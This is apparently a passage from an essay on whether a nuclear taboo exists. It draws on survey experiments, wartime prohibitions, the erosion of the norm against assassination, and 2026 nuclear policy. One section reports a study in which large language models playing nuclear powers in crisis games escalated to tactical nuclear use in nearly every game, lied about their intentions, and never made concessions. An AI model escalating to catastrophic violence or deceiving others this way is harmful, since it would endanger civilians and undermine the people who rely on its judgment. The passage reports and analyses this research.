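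Sagan and Valentino then designed a harder choice, modeled on the one Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015 they showed a representative sample of Americans a made-up news story. As Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) describes it, the United States imposes economic sanctions on Iran, Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. In the story, the war has already killed more than 10,000 American service members, and the invasion would probably kill another 20,000, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and 2 million in another.

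In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange with two critics, Sagan and Valentino report that 56 percent of respondents preferred the strike that killed 100,000 civilians to the invasion. When the question was about approval instead of preference, about 60 percent approved of the strike, whether it killed 100,000 civilians or 2 million.

In another 2015 poll, only 46 percent of Americans called the atomic bombing of Japan the right thing to do, so some people who would not defend the bombing of Hiroshima would apparently approve of a new atomic bombing. Sagan and Valentino attribute this difference to the wording of ordinary polls, which mention the bomb but not the American soldiers who might have died in an invasion of Japan.

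A separate group of Americans read that the air strike would use conventional weapons and still kill 100,000 civilians. In that group, 67 percent preferred the strike to the invasion, compared with 56 percent, still a majority, when the strike was nuclear. This 11-point difference is the study's clearest measure of a nuclear taboo, because only the weapon differs.

The 44 percent who preferred the invasion did not necessarily hold a taboo. Someone who values every life equally could reject the strike simply because it would kill 100,000 people, while the invasion would kill 20,000. The scenario is therefore much better at identifying people who have no taboo than people who have one.

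A large majority of the strike's supporters also said that the Iranian people were partly responsible for it because they had not overthrown their government. Support for the strike was higher among Republicans, older people and those who favored the death penalty for murder.

### How support grows with the number of soldiers saved

The 2015 survey used one figure for American deaths. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026) varied it. Its survey, in the fall of 2024, recruited 2,957 American adults online, with roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and used much the same story. Most groups read that continuing the ground war would kill a given number of American soldiers, from 100 to 40,000 depending on the group, and that a nuclear strike would prevent all of these deaths. One group instead read about political tension and public opposition at home, with no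 mention of American deaths.

The share of participants who preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians rose from 13.8 percent when they were given no figure for American casualties to 50 percent when 40,000 American lives were at stake. For a strike that would kill 2 million, the share rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. More than a fifth of participants would have used a nuclear weapon to save 100 soldiers.

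Participants who changed sides as the number rose seem to have had an objection that a large enough gain could outweigh, like the moral cost, m, in the repeated game. Some said openly what trade they would accept. One wrote, "I think that 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok". The other half, who still refused at 40,000, might have changed sides at a higher number or might have refused at any number, and we can't tell which from the experiment. The group probably included both kinds of people. If so, a population has no single breaking point, and a few more people give way with each increase in the gain.

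Support never passed 50 percent in the survey by Slovic and colleagues, whereas in 2015 a majority of Sagan and Valentino's respondents had chosen the same strike to save only 20,000 soldiers. This difference does not establish that the taboo has grown stronger since then, because Sagan and Valentino surveyed a representative sample, while Slovic and colleagues surveyed people who regularly answer questionnaires for a small payment.

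Slovic and colleagues also asked eight questions to measure how punitive people were, such as whether some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive third or so were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose a nuclear strike. More than 40 percent of the most punitive group chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers. Punitiveness largely explains the gap between the parties. Overall, 43.5 percent of Republicans and 20.6 percent of Democrats chose the smaller strike, but among highly punitive people the figures were 46.9 and 46.7 percent.

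Women supported nuclear strikes more than men did whenever the story gave a figure for American deaths, and less than men did when it gave none. Slovic and colleagues infer that women were more concerned about protecting the troops. These differences matter because the president alone gives the order to use American nuclear weapons, and could be willing to give it even if half the public would refuse.

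### Publics outside the United States

*Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) tested whether Americans were unusually hawkish and other Western democracies had internalized the taboo more fully, as some scholars suspected. In its experiment on American, British, French and Israeli citizens, Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were the least willing. A majority or near-majority in each country would support nuclear use if it was more effective than the conventional options, and support fell as civilian deaths rose. A flat prohibition on nuclear weapons had little influence on opinion in any of the four countries.

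An article in Lawfare adds China to the countries where such surveys find majority or near-majority support for using nuclear weapons, and concludes that there is no nuclear taboo. Like Harald Müller, it treats a taboo as absolute. If a taboo can have exceptions, as Montgomery and Carpenter hold, the same surveys are weaker evidence against it. But even they would struggle to call the Iranian scenario an emergency for the United States, because in Slovic and colleagues' version the United States wins the war either way.

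Another sign of a strong norm is outrage when others violate it. In experiments in India and the United States, a researcher interviewed for The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* found that people supported a nuclear strike by an ally or partner as much as one by their own country. Americans, for example, were no more critical of a nuclear attack on Iran when Israel carried it out. Support was lower only when the attacker was neither an ally nor a partner. People who thought nuclear use wrong in itself would not make that distinction, so this is rather strong evidence that many citizens judge a nuclear attack more by who carries it out than by the use of nuclear weapons itself.

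Fear may weaken restraint further. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* describes an Israeli experiment in which reminders of death raised support for a nuclear strike. The researchers found considerable openness to nuclear weapons even though the sample included Arab citizens of Israel, who tend to be more dovish about using force. Most people answer such surveys at home in peacetime, so the results may understate support for nuclear use during a war, when people would already have death on their minds.

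### What the questionnaire puts on the table

The sharpest criticism of the Iranian survey came from *The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery 2020), which repeated one of the survey's main questions but changed what people read or answered beforehand. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*, Carpenter and Montgomery asked some participants whether international law allows deliberate attacks on civilians, and told some of them that it does not. They asked others whether such attacks are wrong. One group could say in their own words what they would do as president, instead of choosing between an invasion and the destruction of a city.

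People who first thought about law or ethics were much less likely to support striking the city, according to UMass Amherst. So were people who already knew about the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect civilians in war. Carpenter and Montgomery conclude that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians and that most would probably oppose such a strike in a real case.

Their evidence is about killing civilians, though, and only indirectly about nuclear weapons. If people reject the strike because it would destroy a city, they might still accept the use of a small nuclear weapon against troops in a desert. The norm against killing civilians would then prevent most nuclear attacks, even without a separate taboo on the bomb.

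In their reply, Sagan and Valentino stress that they had found the American answers deeply troubling and had called for research on how to change them. Both sides want to learn how to strengthen such norms, and both think people's answers can change. They disagree about which answers would prevail in a war. In a real crisis, government lawyers would presumably raise the Geneva Conventions, while generals and soldiers' families would talk about the invasion, and neither questionnaire reproduces that argument.

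The survey format also creates a deeper problem, because a taboo works largely by keeping the idea of a nuclear strike from coming up, and the survey presents it as one of two normal choices. The experiment can therefore measure only how people respond when offered the option, not how likely they are to raise it themselves. Carpenter and Montgomery's open question is better in this respect, because participants had to think of the nuclear strike on their own. In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen test whether taking part in such surveys changes how sensitive people are to the laws of war, or even what they think those laws say.

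Support for a nuclear strike also depends on the alternatives offered. It fell when Sagan and Valentino's participants could choose a diplomatic settlement. According to War on the Rocks, 41.1 percent chose the settlement and 40.3 percent still preferred the strike.

Adding a more destructive option can increase support for using nuclear weapons. Later in their survey, Slovic and colleagues let all participants choose among continuing the ground war, a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people and one that would kill 2 million. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. In this group, 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had first seen only the smaller strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon stayed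 at about 32 percent. Across both groups, 59 people switched from a nuclear strike to the ground war after seeing both strikes.

This finding is worrying because military staffs usually give leaders a range of options. An adviser could, perhaps unintentionally, make a limited nuclear strike look moderate by placing it next to a massive one. Slovic and colleagues recommend that every set of nuclear options include a genuine non-nuclear one, and that the procedure guarantee time for dissent.

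Describing the effects of a nuclear weapon makes people less willing to use it. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, published by the antiwar group World BEYOND War, summarizes a study in which vivid information reduced support for using nuclear weapons, for both moral and self-interested reasons. Without that information, large numbers of Americans, and sometimes a majority, were willing to use them. The study calls the taboo fragile "if it exists". People who hold a taboo should not need a description of the injuries to refuse, so the finding is better evidence that education can produce restraint than that a taboo is already producing it.

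### Aversion to the weapon itself

The experiment by Herzog and colleagues gives the strongest experimental support for the taboo. In January 2023, they asked 1,046 Americans to imagine that Japan was fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States could help by bombing a Chinese or Russian weapons factory. Each participant compared ten pairs of possible strikes. The researchers randomly varied the type of weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

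This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes approval while the others stay the same. Participants rated the strikes from 1 to 5.

| Change in the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 (may be chance) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
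| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Herzog and colleagues conclude that the number of deaths mattered most, and 71 percent of participants called it very important, compared with 58 percent for the type of weapon. But in participants' ratings, switching from conventional to nuclear weapons lowered approval more than increasing deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" did. The comparison is rough, since nobody knows how many deaths participants had in mind, but it suggests that the type of weapon influenced them more than they realized.

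When participants had to choose, 76 percent picked a non-nuclear strike over a nuclear one that was more likely to succeed. Fear of retaliation does not explain this preference well. About 87 percent expected a significant Chinese counterattack after a conventional strike and about 88 percent after a chemical one, yet participants disliked the chemical strike far more. They also thought biological weapons were more likely than nuclear ones to provoke a counterattack.

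Raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered approval of a conventional strike by 0.72 points but of a nuclear strike by only 0.30. Participants probably assumed that a nuclear weapon would kill many people whatever the description said. If so, they disliked the nuclear label partly because of the consequences they expected, including some the researchers did not mention, such as fallout.

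These results are compatible with those of the Iran surveys, though they look very different. The strike on the factory would have helped an ally at the risk of war with a nuclear power, and it would have saved no American soldiers in particular. With so little to gain and several other weapons available, even a moderate aversion to nuclear weapons was enough to make people choose something else. In the Iran scenario, thousands of American lives were at stake, and for many people this outweighed a moderate aversion. Herzog and colleagues accept that the public might care more about effectiveness if the stakes were much higher, for example after an attack on American territory.

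The public's aversion to nuclear weapons seems real, and it reflects more than the number of people the weapons would kill. But people tend to weigh it against other considerations rather than treat it as an absolute prohibition, at least when researchers ask them to choose. Herzog and colleagues found no weapon that the public rejected in every case.

### From survey answers to decisions

Participants in these surveys decide in a few minutes, and their choices have no real consequences. According to Stanford News, Sagan and Valentino argue that people might be even more willing to use the bomb in a real war, because a survey cannot recreate the urgency and emotion that Americans felt in 1945.

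That may be true of the public, but leaders also face pressures against using nuclear weapons. Participants in the Iranian scenario learn how many soldiers the strike will save, and those in Slovic and colleagues' version learn that it will hasten the end of the war. A real president would have no such guarantee. During the wars in Korea and Vietnam, officials disagreed about whether there were useful targets for nuclear weapons and whether using them would bring in another great power. A president would also bear the blame for using them.

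Tens of thousands of American soldiers died in each of those wars, which is within or above the range that persuaded up to half of Slovic and colleagues' participants to support a nuclear strike. Presidents still did not use nuclear weapons. Either they were more reluctant than the public or they doubted that the bomb would help, and the records contain evidence of both. But leaders are not always more reluctant than the public, as Eisenhower and Dulles showed in 1953.

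Public opinion can restrain a leader only if the leader pays attention to it. Herzog and colleagues cite three experiments suggesting that people in power do. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that seeing polling data changed British MPs' views on international issues. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public opposition made military officers wary of recommending force. Smetana and colleagues (2025) found that the public's preferences can affect policymakers' willingness to support using nuclear weapons. However, Inkstick points out that most Americans want stricter gun laws and that this has had little effect on federal policy.

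If leaders do listen to the public, it can hold them back from a nuclear strike or push them toward one. Nixon canceled Operation Duck Hook after huge protests, in a war that many Americans already wanted to leave. A president fighting a war that the enemy had started might find that half the country favored a nuclear strike. Peacetime polls would have given little warning of this, because their questions cover the use of nuclear weapons but not the soldiers whose lives a strike might save. Sagan and Valentino therefore doubt that public opinion would seriously constrain a president in wartime.

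The surveys are least informative about what would happen before a president had to choose. Officials decide which plans to prepare and which to show the president. State Department planners turned down Samuel Cohen's designs without consulting the public. A taboo among a few hundred such people could prevent nuclear use even if half the public would accept it. That taboo could also disappear when a new administration replaced them, without any change in the polls.

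### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used three large language models instead of human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and they could lie.

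At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
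| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to imitate accidents and unauthorized acts. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these replacements, although the actions it had chosen were already extreme. Only Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

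GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline, and every time in games where it would lose if it was behind at a fixed turn. Payne suggests that its training had given it a high threshold for escalation instead of an absolute prohibition. The same description fits many of the Americans who answered the surveys.

The resemblance is easy to overrate because Payne had no human players in the same games. His figure of 95 percent can be compared only with the historical record, which contains no similar series of crises. An earlier study that he cites, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), did include people, and found that language models acted significantly more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. If that holds generally, a model's willingness to use nuclear weapons is a poor guide to a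 human leader's.

The games also pushed toward escalation. They had winners and losers, and nobody died in them. Some instructions told a player that "this opportunity may not come again" and described one leader as unpredictable. As in the surveys, nuclear strikes were on the list of options from the start. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and is more interested in how the models reason than in predicting wars.

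He offers two explanations for the weak taboo. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Alternatively, the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because historians can observe only the crises that ended without nuclear use. The second point is good, but games between AI models cannot add to the evidence for it.

The games do show that a model can know about a prohibition without being restrained by it. The models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about Hiroshima as well as Cold War plans that treat small nuclear weapons as usable. In their reasoning, all three recognized the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, on which the taboo depends, and treated crossing it as a serious step. Even so, at least one of them crossed it in nearly every game.

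## What happens to prohibitions when the payoffs change

A government that gives up little by obeying a prohibition today may give up a great deal by obeying it in ten years. A war can make the forbidden act more useful, and a new technology can make it cheaper or less harmful. Governments may still obey the prohibition, or they may reinterpret it to forbid something different. The prohibition may also collapse, and governments then do openly what they once condemned. Or governments may keep the prohibition in name while adding exceptions until it forbids very little, which scholars call hollowing out. Hollowing out is hard to recognize early, because each new exception can look like a reasonable reinterpretation.

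### Three prohibitions in the Second World War

Between the world wars, governments tried to limit three ways of fighting: poison gas, submarine attacks without warning on merchant ships, and the bombing of civilians. Britain, France and Germany all professed to respect these limits in September 1939, but only the ban on gas survived the war between them.

A 1936 protocol accepted by more than forty states required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. Germany lifted its restrictions on submarine attacks step by step during the first year of the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The limits on bombing lasted hardly any longer. Britain began bombing the industrial Ruhr in May 1940, the day after German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam, and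 by 1942 the Royal Air Force was aiming at the residential areas of German cities.

Jeffrey Legro compared the three prohibitions in his 1997 article *Which Norms Matter?* He first checked whether the strongest norm had held best, rating each one by how precise its rules were, how well they had survived earlier challenges, and how widely governments accepted them. The submarine rule came out strongest and the limits on bombing weakest, with the ban on gas in between. Norm strength correctly predicts that the limits on bombing would fail, but wrongly predicts that the submarine rule would outlast the ban on gas.

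Legro's own explanation is organizational culture, meaning the beliefs within a military service about the right way to fight a war.

| Prohibition | Strength before the war | Military culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Strongest | German submariners prepared to attack trade, while the Royal Navy relied on battleships | Germany broke it first and Britain followed |
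| Use of gas | Intermediate | No major army built its plans around gas | Held in Europe |
| Bombing of civilians | Weakest | The Royal Air Force believed in strategic bombing, while the German air force planned mainly to support the army | Collapsed |

The Royal Navy followed the rules of submarine warfare for months after Germany began breaking them, although it could easily have justified retaliation. German army commanders wanted a fast-moving war and associated gas with the trenches of the First World War.

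Payoffs explain much of the same pattern. Britain depended on imports by sea far more than Germany did, so Germany stood to gain more from a submarine war than it could lose if Britain replied in kind. Obeying the rule was also dangerous, because even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink a submarine that surfaced to give a warning. After France fell, bombing was almost the only way Britain could attack Germany. Gas offered neither side a comparable advantage.

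The timing of Britain's bombing campaign is harder to explain by payoffs. In May 1940 Germany had the stronger air force, so Britain had good reason to avoid an exchange of raids. British bombers were also very inaccurate. An official study in 1941 found that only one in three of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Britain's air force leaders had committed themselves to bombing long before they had evidence that it worked, as Legro's explanation predicts.

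Explanations based on culture and on payoffs are mostly compatible, however, because governments rely largely on their own officers to judge what a weapon is worth. In the repeated game, military culture helps determine T, the payoff from breaking the rule alone, which is a fixed input in the payoff-based models. In July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, Winston Churchill dismissed the moral objections to using gas on Germany and asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded calculation of whether to do it. They advised that gas would not be decisive, and he reluctantly dropped the idea. The prohibition held even though Churchill had not internalized it, because his officers saw little to gain from breaking it.

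Legro's explanation has weaknesses too. American submarine crews had trained mainly to attack warships, yet their government abandoned the rule on the first day of its war. A military's plans may also reflect a sound judgment of what works, in which case "culture" explains little that payoffs don't. The norm may also partly shape the culture, as the stigma on gas suggests.

A prohibition that collapses in practice may survive in law. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rule, but it did not add to his sentence for this, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had testified that the United States fought the same way in the Pacific. Norms can also recover from collapse. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions explicitly prohibited attacks on civilians, and that norm is now central to arguments about nuclear weapons.

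### Norms as subjects of argument

Under Legro's criteria, a norm holds if it is strong enough. Goddard and Larkin describe a newer school that studies norm contestation, meaning open or tacit dispute over what a norm means, when it applies or whether it is valid. In this view, officials usually face several conflicting norms. For example, a president who believes that using nuclear weapons is wrong also believes in a duty to defend the country.

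Which norm prevails depends on who wins the argument. One way to win is to persuade people to share your moral view. Another is to use an opponent's own principles to make their position hard to defend, which Goddard and Larkin call rhetorical coercion. When the US Navy and Air Force fought over money and strategy in 1949, both made moral arguments to Congress. One side invoked the protection of civilians, and the other invoked the right to retaliate.

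Goddard and Larkin's main example of a technology that reopens such disputes is the precise, low-yield nuclear weapon. The warhead they cite for the American Minuteman III missile has the force of 300,000 tons of TNT, and half of such warheads would land within about 120 to 200 meters of the target. The B61-12, a guided bomb, may land within five meters. A weapon that lands close to its target needs less force to destroy it, so the B61-12's crew can set it to one of four yields, from 300 to 50,000 tons.

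Goddard and Larkin cite a 2009 estimate by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press of the deaths from a US strike on China's missile silos. Minuteman missiles would kill 3 to 4 million people, while precise low-yield weapons might kill as few as 700. The estimate assumes that the weapons explode in the air, which produces much less fallout than an explosion on the ground. It covers only the strike, not China's reply. Near a city, even a small nuclear weapon would kill a great many people.

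### Five predictions about precise nuclear weapons

Goddard and Larkin ask how such weapons would affect nuclear restraint, and the answer depends on why governments have held back so far.

If leaders have held back from using nuclear weapons because nuclear war would be too destructive, they are more likely to use precise ones. They might expect a small strike to bring only a small reply, or none. William Perry, a former US secretary of defense, testified in 2017 that he could not imagine recommending a nuclear first strike, because it would probably end civilization. A leader who expected 700 deaths would not have that reason to refuse. General James Cartwright, who once commanded the American nuclear forces, said in an interview that precision could make these weapons more usable.

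If deterrence depends mainly on whether the threat is believable, the prediction reverses. An enemy may doubt that a president would destroy a city over a small nuclear attack, but may well believe in a limited reply. It would then be less likely to attack, and nobody would use nuclear weapons. But a very accurate arsenal could also destroy the enemy's weapons before launch, and an enemy that feared such a strike might fire first.

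Cost and credibility are both explanations based on payoffs, so even a scholar who was certain that payoffs explain nuclear restraint could not say whether precise weapons would strengthen or weaken that restraint.

The moral explanations also differ on whether accuracy matters. If nuclear weapons are taboo as a class, accuracy should change nothing, because a small nuclear weapon is still a nuclear weapon. In a survey experiment by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an uninhabited area, which suggests their objection does not depend on civilian deaths. But if people object to nuclear weapons because they kill civilians, a weapon that kills few civilians removes most of the objection. Some advocates of precise nuclear weapons accept that such weapons would make nuclear use more thinkable, and would offset the danger with other commitments,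 such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

In the earlier example of the repeated game, a moral cost (m) of 8 made restraint safe at any discount factor when T was 11. If the moral cost consists entirely of concern for the victims, greater accuracy might cut it to 2, and the threshold discount factor would rise to 6/8, or 0.75. If the moral cost attaches to the type of weapon, it stays at 8. Greater accuracy can therefore weaken restraint even if it doesn't raise the weapon's military value.

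On the contestation account, the outcome depends on whose arguments win. In the 1980s, American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence because it relied on weapons of mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that this was a moral reason to build more accurate weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which promoted the 2017 treaty banning them, calls them the most "inhumane and indiscriminate weapons ever created". Advocates of precise weapons can reply that an accurate bomb does discriminate. If enough governments accepted that reply, they might draw the main moral line between precise and imprecise weapons instead of between nuclear and conventional ones. The campaign would then have helped weaken the taboo it meant to strengthen.

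Contestation can lead either way, so it is hardly a prediction. It is useful because it points to evidence that the other explanations neglect, namely which arguments officials, allies and the public come to accept. For nuclear weapons, that evidence so far consists mostly of speeches and strategy papers. The norm against assassination has gone through a similar dispute, and governments have acted on the result.

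### Drones and the norm against assassination

In 1976 President Gerald Ford forbade US government employees to take part in political assassination. Banka and Quinn, in *Killing Norms Softly*, find that an American norm against targeted killing lasted from then until 2001. American officials criticized Israel for killing Palestinian activists. After the September 11 attacks, the United States adopted the practice itself.

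The attacks made killing suspected terrorists look much more valuable, and armed drones let the United States do it without risking a pilot. Goddard and Larkin summarize Pratt (2022) as arguing that precise strikes let officials justify the killings by appealing to two accepted norms, self-defense and sparing civilians, even though a third norm seemed to forbid them. Officials also called the practice "targeted killing", which made it sound like part of a war.

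By 2018 the United States had carried out at least 850 such killings in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures cited by The Intercept (2018). Between 4,100 and 6,200 people died, of whom between 600 and 1,250 were probably civilians. The Obama administration's lawyers drew on arguments developed by Israeli military lawyers, including Daniel Reisner, who said in 2009, "If you do something for long enough, the world will accept it."

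Secrecy helped too. The government officially kept the program secret but leaked and selectively disclosed enough for the public to know about it, a policy Banka and Quinn call "quasi-secrecy". This allowed people to get used to the killings before anyone had to defend them in full.

In *Case 1* (2022), a chapter on targeted killing, Pratt concludes that the prohibition had not eroded. It still influenced how the United States used force, but it now referred to something different. Banka and Quinn, quoted in a review published by ISSF, similarly write that the norm was not erased but its scope shrank. The reviewer wonders whether the American ban was ever a firmly established norm. If it was not, the case is weaker evidence of how strong prohibitions fail.

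The next few years make the more comforting interpretation harder to accept. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026), Duroy and Luca Trenta call this the first time either country had directly killed a sitting head of state. During the Cold War, the United States plotted against Fidel Castro in secret. When it later attacked places where Muammar Gaddafi or Saddam Hussein might be, it was careful to say that their deaths would have been incidental. This time both governments publicly embraced the killing and justified it by citing what Khamenei had done, without offering a credible legal argument.

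As late as 2022, some scholars expected the exception for terrorists to keep applying only to people who held no state office. Duroy and Trenta trace how it spread to state officials. Governments first justified killing suspected terrorists by stretching the law of self-defense. In 2020 the United States killed an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani, and soon replaced its legal explanation with talk of the American blood on his hands. Other governments said little. Each killing made the next one easier to justify, until leaders stopped giving legal reasons.

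Reinterpretation and hollowing out may therefore be stages of one process rather than alternatives. Pratt described the norm when it still shaped what officials felt they had to justify, and by 2026 they felt less need to justify anything. Writing two days after the killing, Duroy and Trenta did not declare the norm dead. They thought other states' reactions would largely decide its future.

### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

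Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that disputes over a norm's application are normal and can strengthen the norm by making it clearer, while disputes over its validity tend to weaken it. A dispute over application is about whether the norm covers a particular case and what it requires there, such as whether tear gas counts as a chemical weapon. A dispute over validity is about whether anyone should have to obey the norm at all, as when Germany defended gas in 1915 as no crueler than shells.

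They consider a norm stable as long as states mostly comply with it and still describe breaches as breaches. They consider it eroding when breaches become common and states stop calling them breaches. A norm that is constantly violated is therefore not stable, even if states loudly condemn the violations.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example of a useful dispute concerns the responsibility to protect. Under this principle, which UN members adopted in 2005, every state must protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and other states should step in if it fails. After a cyclone hit Myanmar in 2008 and its military rulers refused foreign aid, France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to apply the principle. Other governments disagreed, and the argument made it clear that natural disasters are generally not covered unless the government itself causes mass harm. Hardly anyone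 questioned the principle itself. But states seldom act on it, so it is robust only in a rather weak sense, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann themselves call its application inconsistent.

The ban on commercial whaling developed in the opposite direction. The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium in 1982, and by the end of the decade all commercial whaling had stopped. Campaigners had persuaded many governments, but the United States had also threatened to ban seafood imports from countries that undermined the moratorium and to shut them out of its fishing grounds. The dispute then moved from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission and did the same in 2019.

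Payoffs probably mattered here as well. In 1988 the United States stopped giving foreign fleets any share of the fish in its waters, so it could no longer threaten to take their share away. Whaling states may have begun to dispute the whaling ban's validity partly because defying it no longer put their access to those fish at risk. If so, their open challenge was a result of the ban's weakness as well as a cause of it.

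Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, extended the comparison to six norms, including the ban on torture and two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade. They again found that norms weakened when challengers disputed their core claims and stayed robust when challengers disputed only how to apply them, provided those disputes did not become permanent. In the four modern cases, disputes shifted to the core claims when states thought international institutions were treating them unfairly. In the two historical cases, the challengers' power mattered more.

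*Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) compares two modern cases. In 2009 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. African governments objected, and when the court and the UN Security Council did not respond to their criticism, the objections spread and became a challenge to the duty to prosecute. When the United States disputed the ban on torture during its war on terror, few other states joined in, partly because a UN committee remained open to argument. This suggests that states need somewhere to take their complaints if a prohibition is to last.

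The distinction between application and validity is useful but hard to draw during a dispute. Lesch and colleagues warn that a dispute over application can conceal a deeper challenge or gradually weaken a norm. This appears to have happened with assassination. For years American and Israeli lawyers argued only about whom the law allowed their governments to kill, without having to say that assassination was acceptable. The condition that disputes must not become permanent can account for this case, but nobody can say in advance how many years count as permanent. Six norms are also too few to separate the effect of the arguments from that of power and payoffs.

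### Nuclear policy in 2026

The expiry of the New START treaty on February 5, 2026 left the United States and Russia without any legally binding restrictions on their nuclear forces, as Woolf (2026) notes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*. The treaty limited the number of deployed weapons but did not restrict their use, so its end did not directly change the norm of non-use. But it removed one of the few settings in which the two governments regularly dealt with each other over nuclear weapons.

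In August 2026 the Pentagon was preparing new guidance on how the United States might use nuclear weapons. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, told a conference in Omaha that officials wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options". He argued that these should match American interests in regional crises, where the country's survival is not at stake. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said the aim was to make adversaries less willing to consider using nuclear weapons in a regional war, "so it is about deterrence first and foremost". Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said he was concerned about the growth of adversaries' regional nuclear forces.

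NBC News reported that the review behind the guidance would also put less emphasis on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could do damage. A senior congressional staff member told NBC that this contradicted President Trump's promise of a stronger deterrent.

By contrast, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) criticizes the plans as a stark shift toward fighting with tactical nuclear weapons. It raises the question of whether the United States will come to rely on threats to start a nuclear war to defend other regions. It also notes a possible benefit, because a country that no longer tries to dominate at the strategic level has less reason to enlarge its arsenal.

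Correll's statement follows the argument that usable weapons prevent nuclear war by making threats credible, while the association's worry is closer to the argument that usable weapons are eventually used. Neither view has been tested, and the officials' stated aims do not show how a president would use the options in a crisis.

None of the three officials claimed that nuclear weapons are ordinary weapons, as the Eisenhower administration had, so they appear to dispute only how the norm of non-use applies. But Woolf says the norm grew out of the idea that nuclear weapons are only for the most extreme circumstances. Preparing to use them when the country's survival is not at stake challenges that idea, even if the purpose is deterrence. Earlier governments also planned for limited nuclear war, so the plans alone are weak evidence that the norm is eroding. It would be stronger evidence if allies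 and other nuclear powers came to treat limited use in a regional crisis as legitimate.

Woolf recommends that the nuclear powers reissue past statements about the dangers of unrestrained competition and reaffirm that they will cooperate to reduce nuclear risks. In the best-known of these statements, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. A government would give up little by repeating it, so the statement would not restrain one that saw a large gain in using the bomb. It also leaves open whether a single low-yield strike counts as a nuclear war.

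## Prohibitions on making a technology rather than using it

The nuclear and chemical taboos began as prohibitions on using weapons that governments already owned or could easily make. A ban on general AI would have to stop people from building it. The closest precedents come from biology, where governments and scientists have tried to keep people from making germ weapons, human clones, genetically edited babies and mirror bacteria.

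### Use, possession and development

A ban on use, such as the Geneva Protocol, applies only to the final act. A ban on possession, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, also covers stockpiles. A ban on development applies earlier, to the work leading to the banned technology, when there may be nothing yet to count or destroy.

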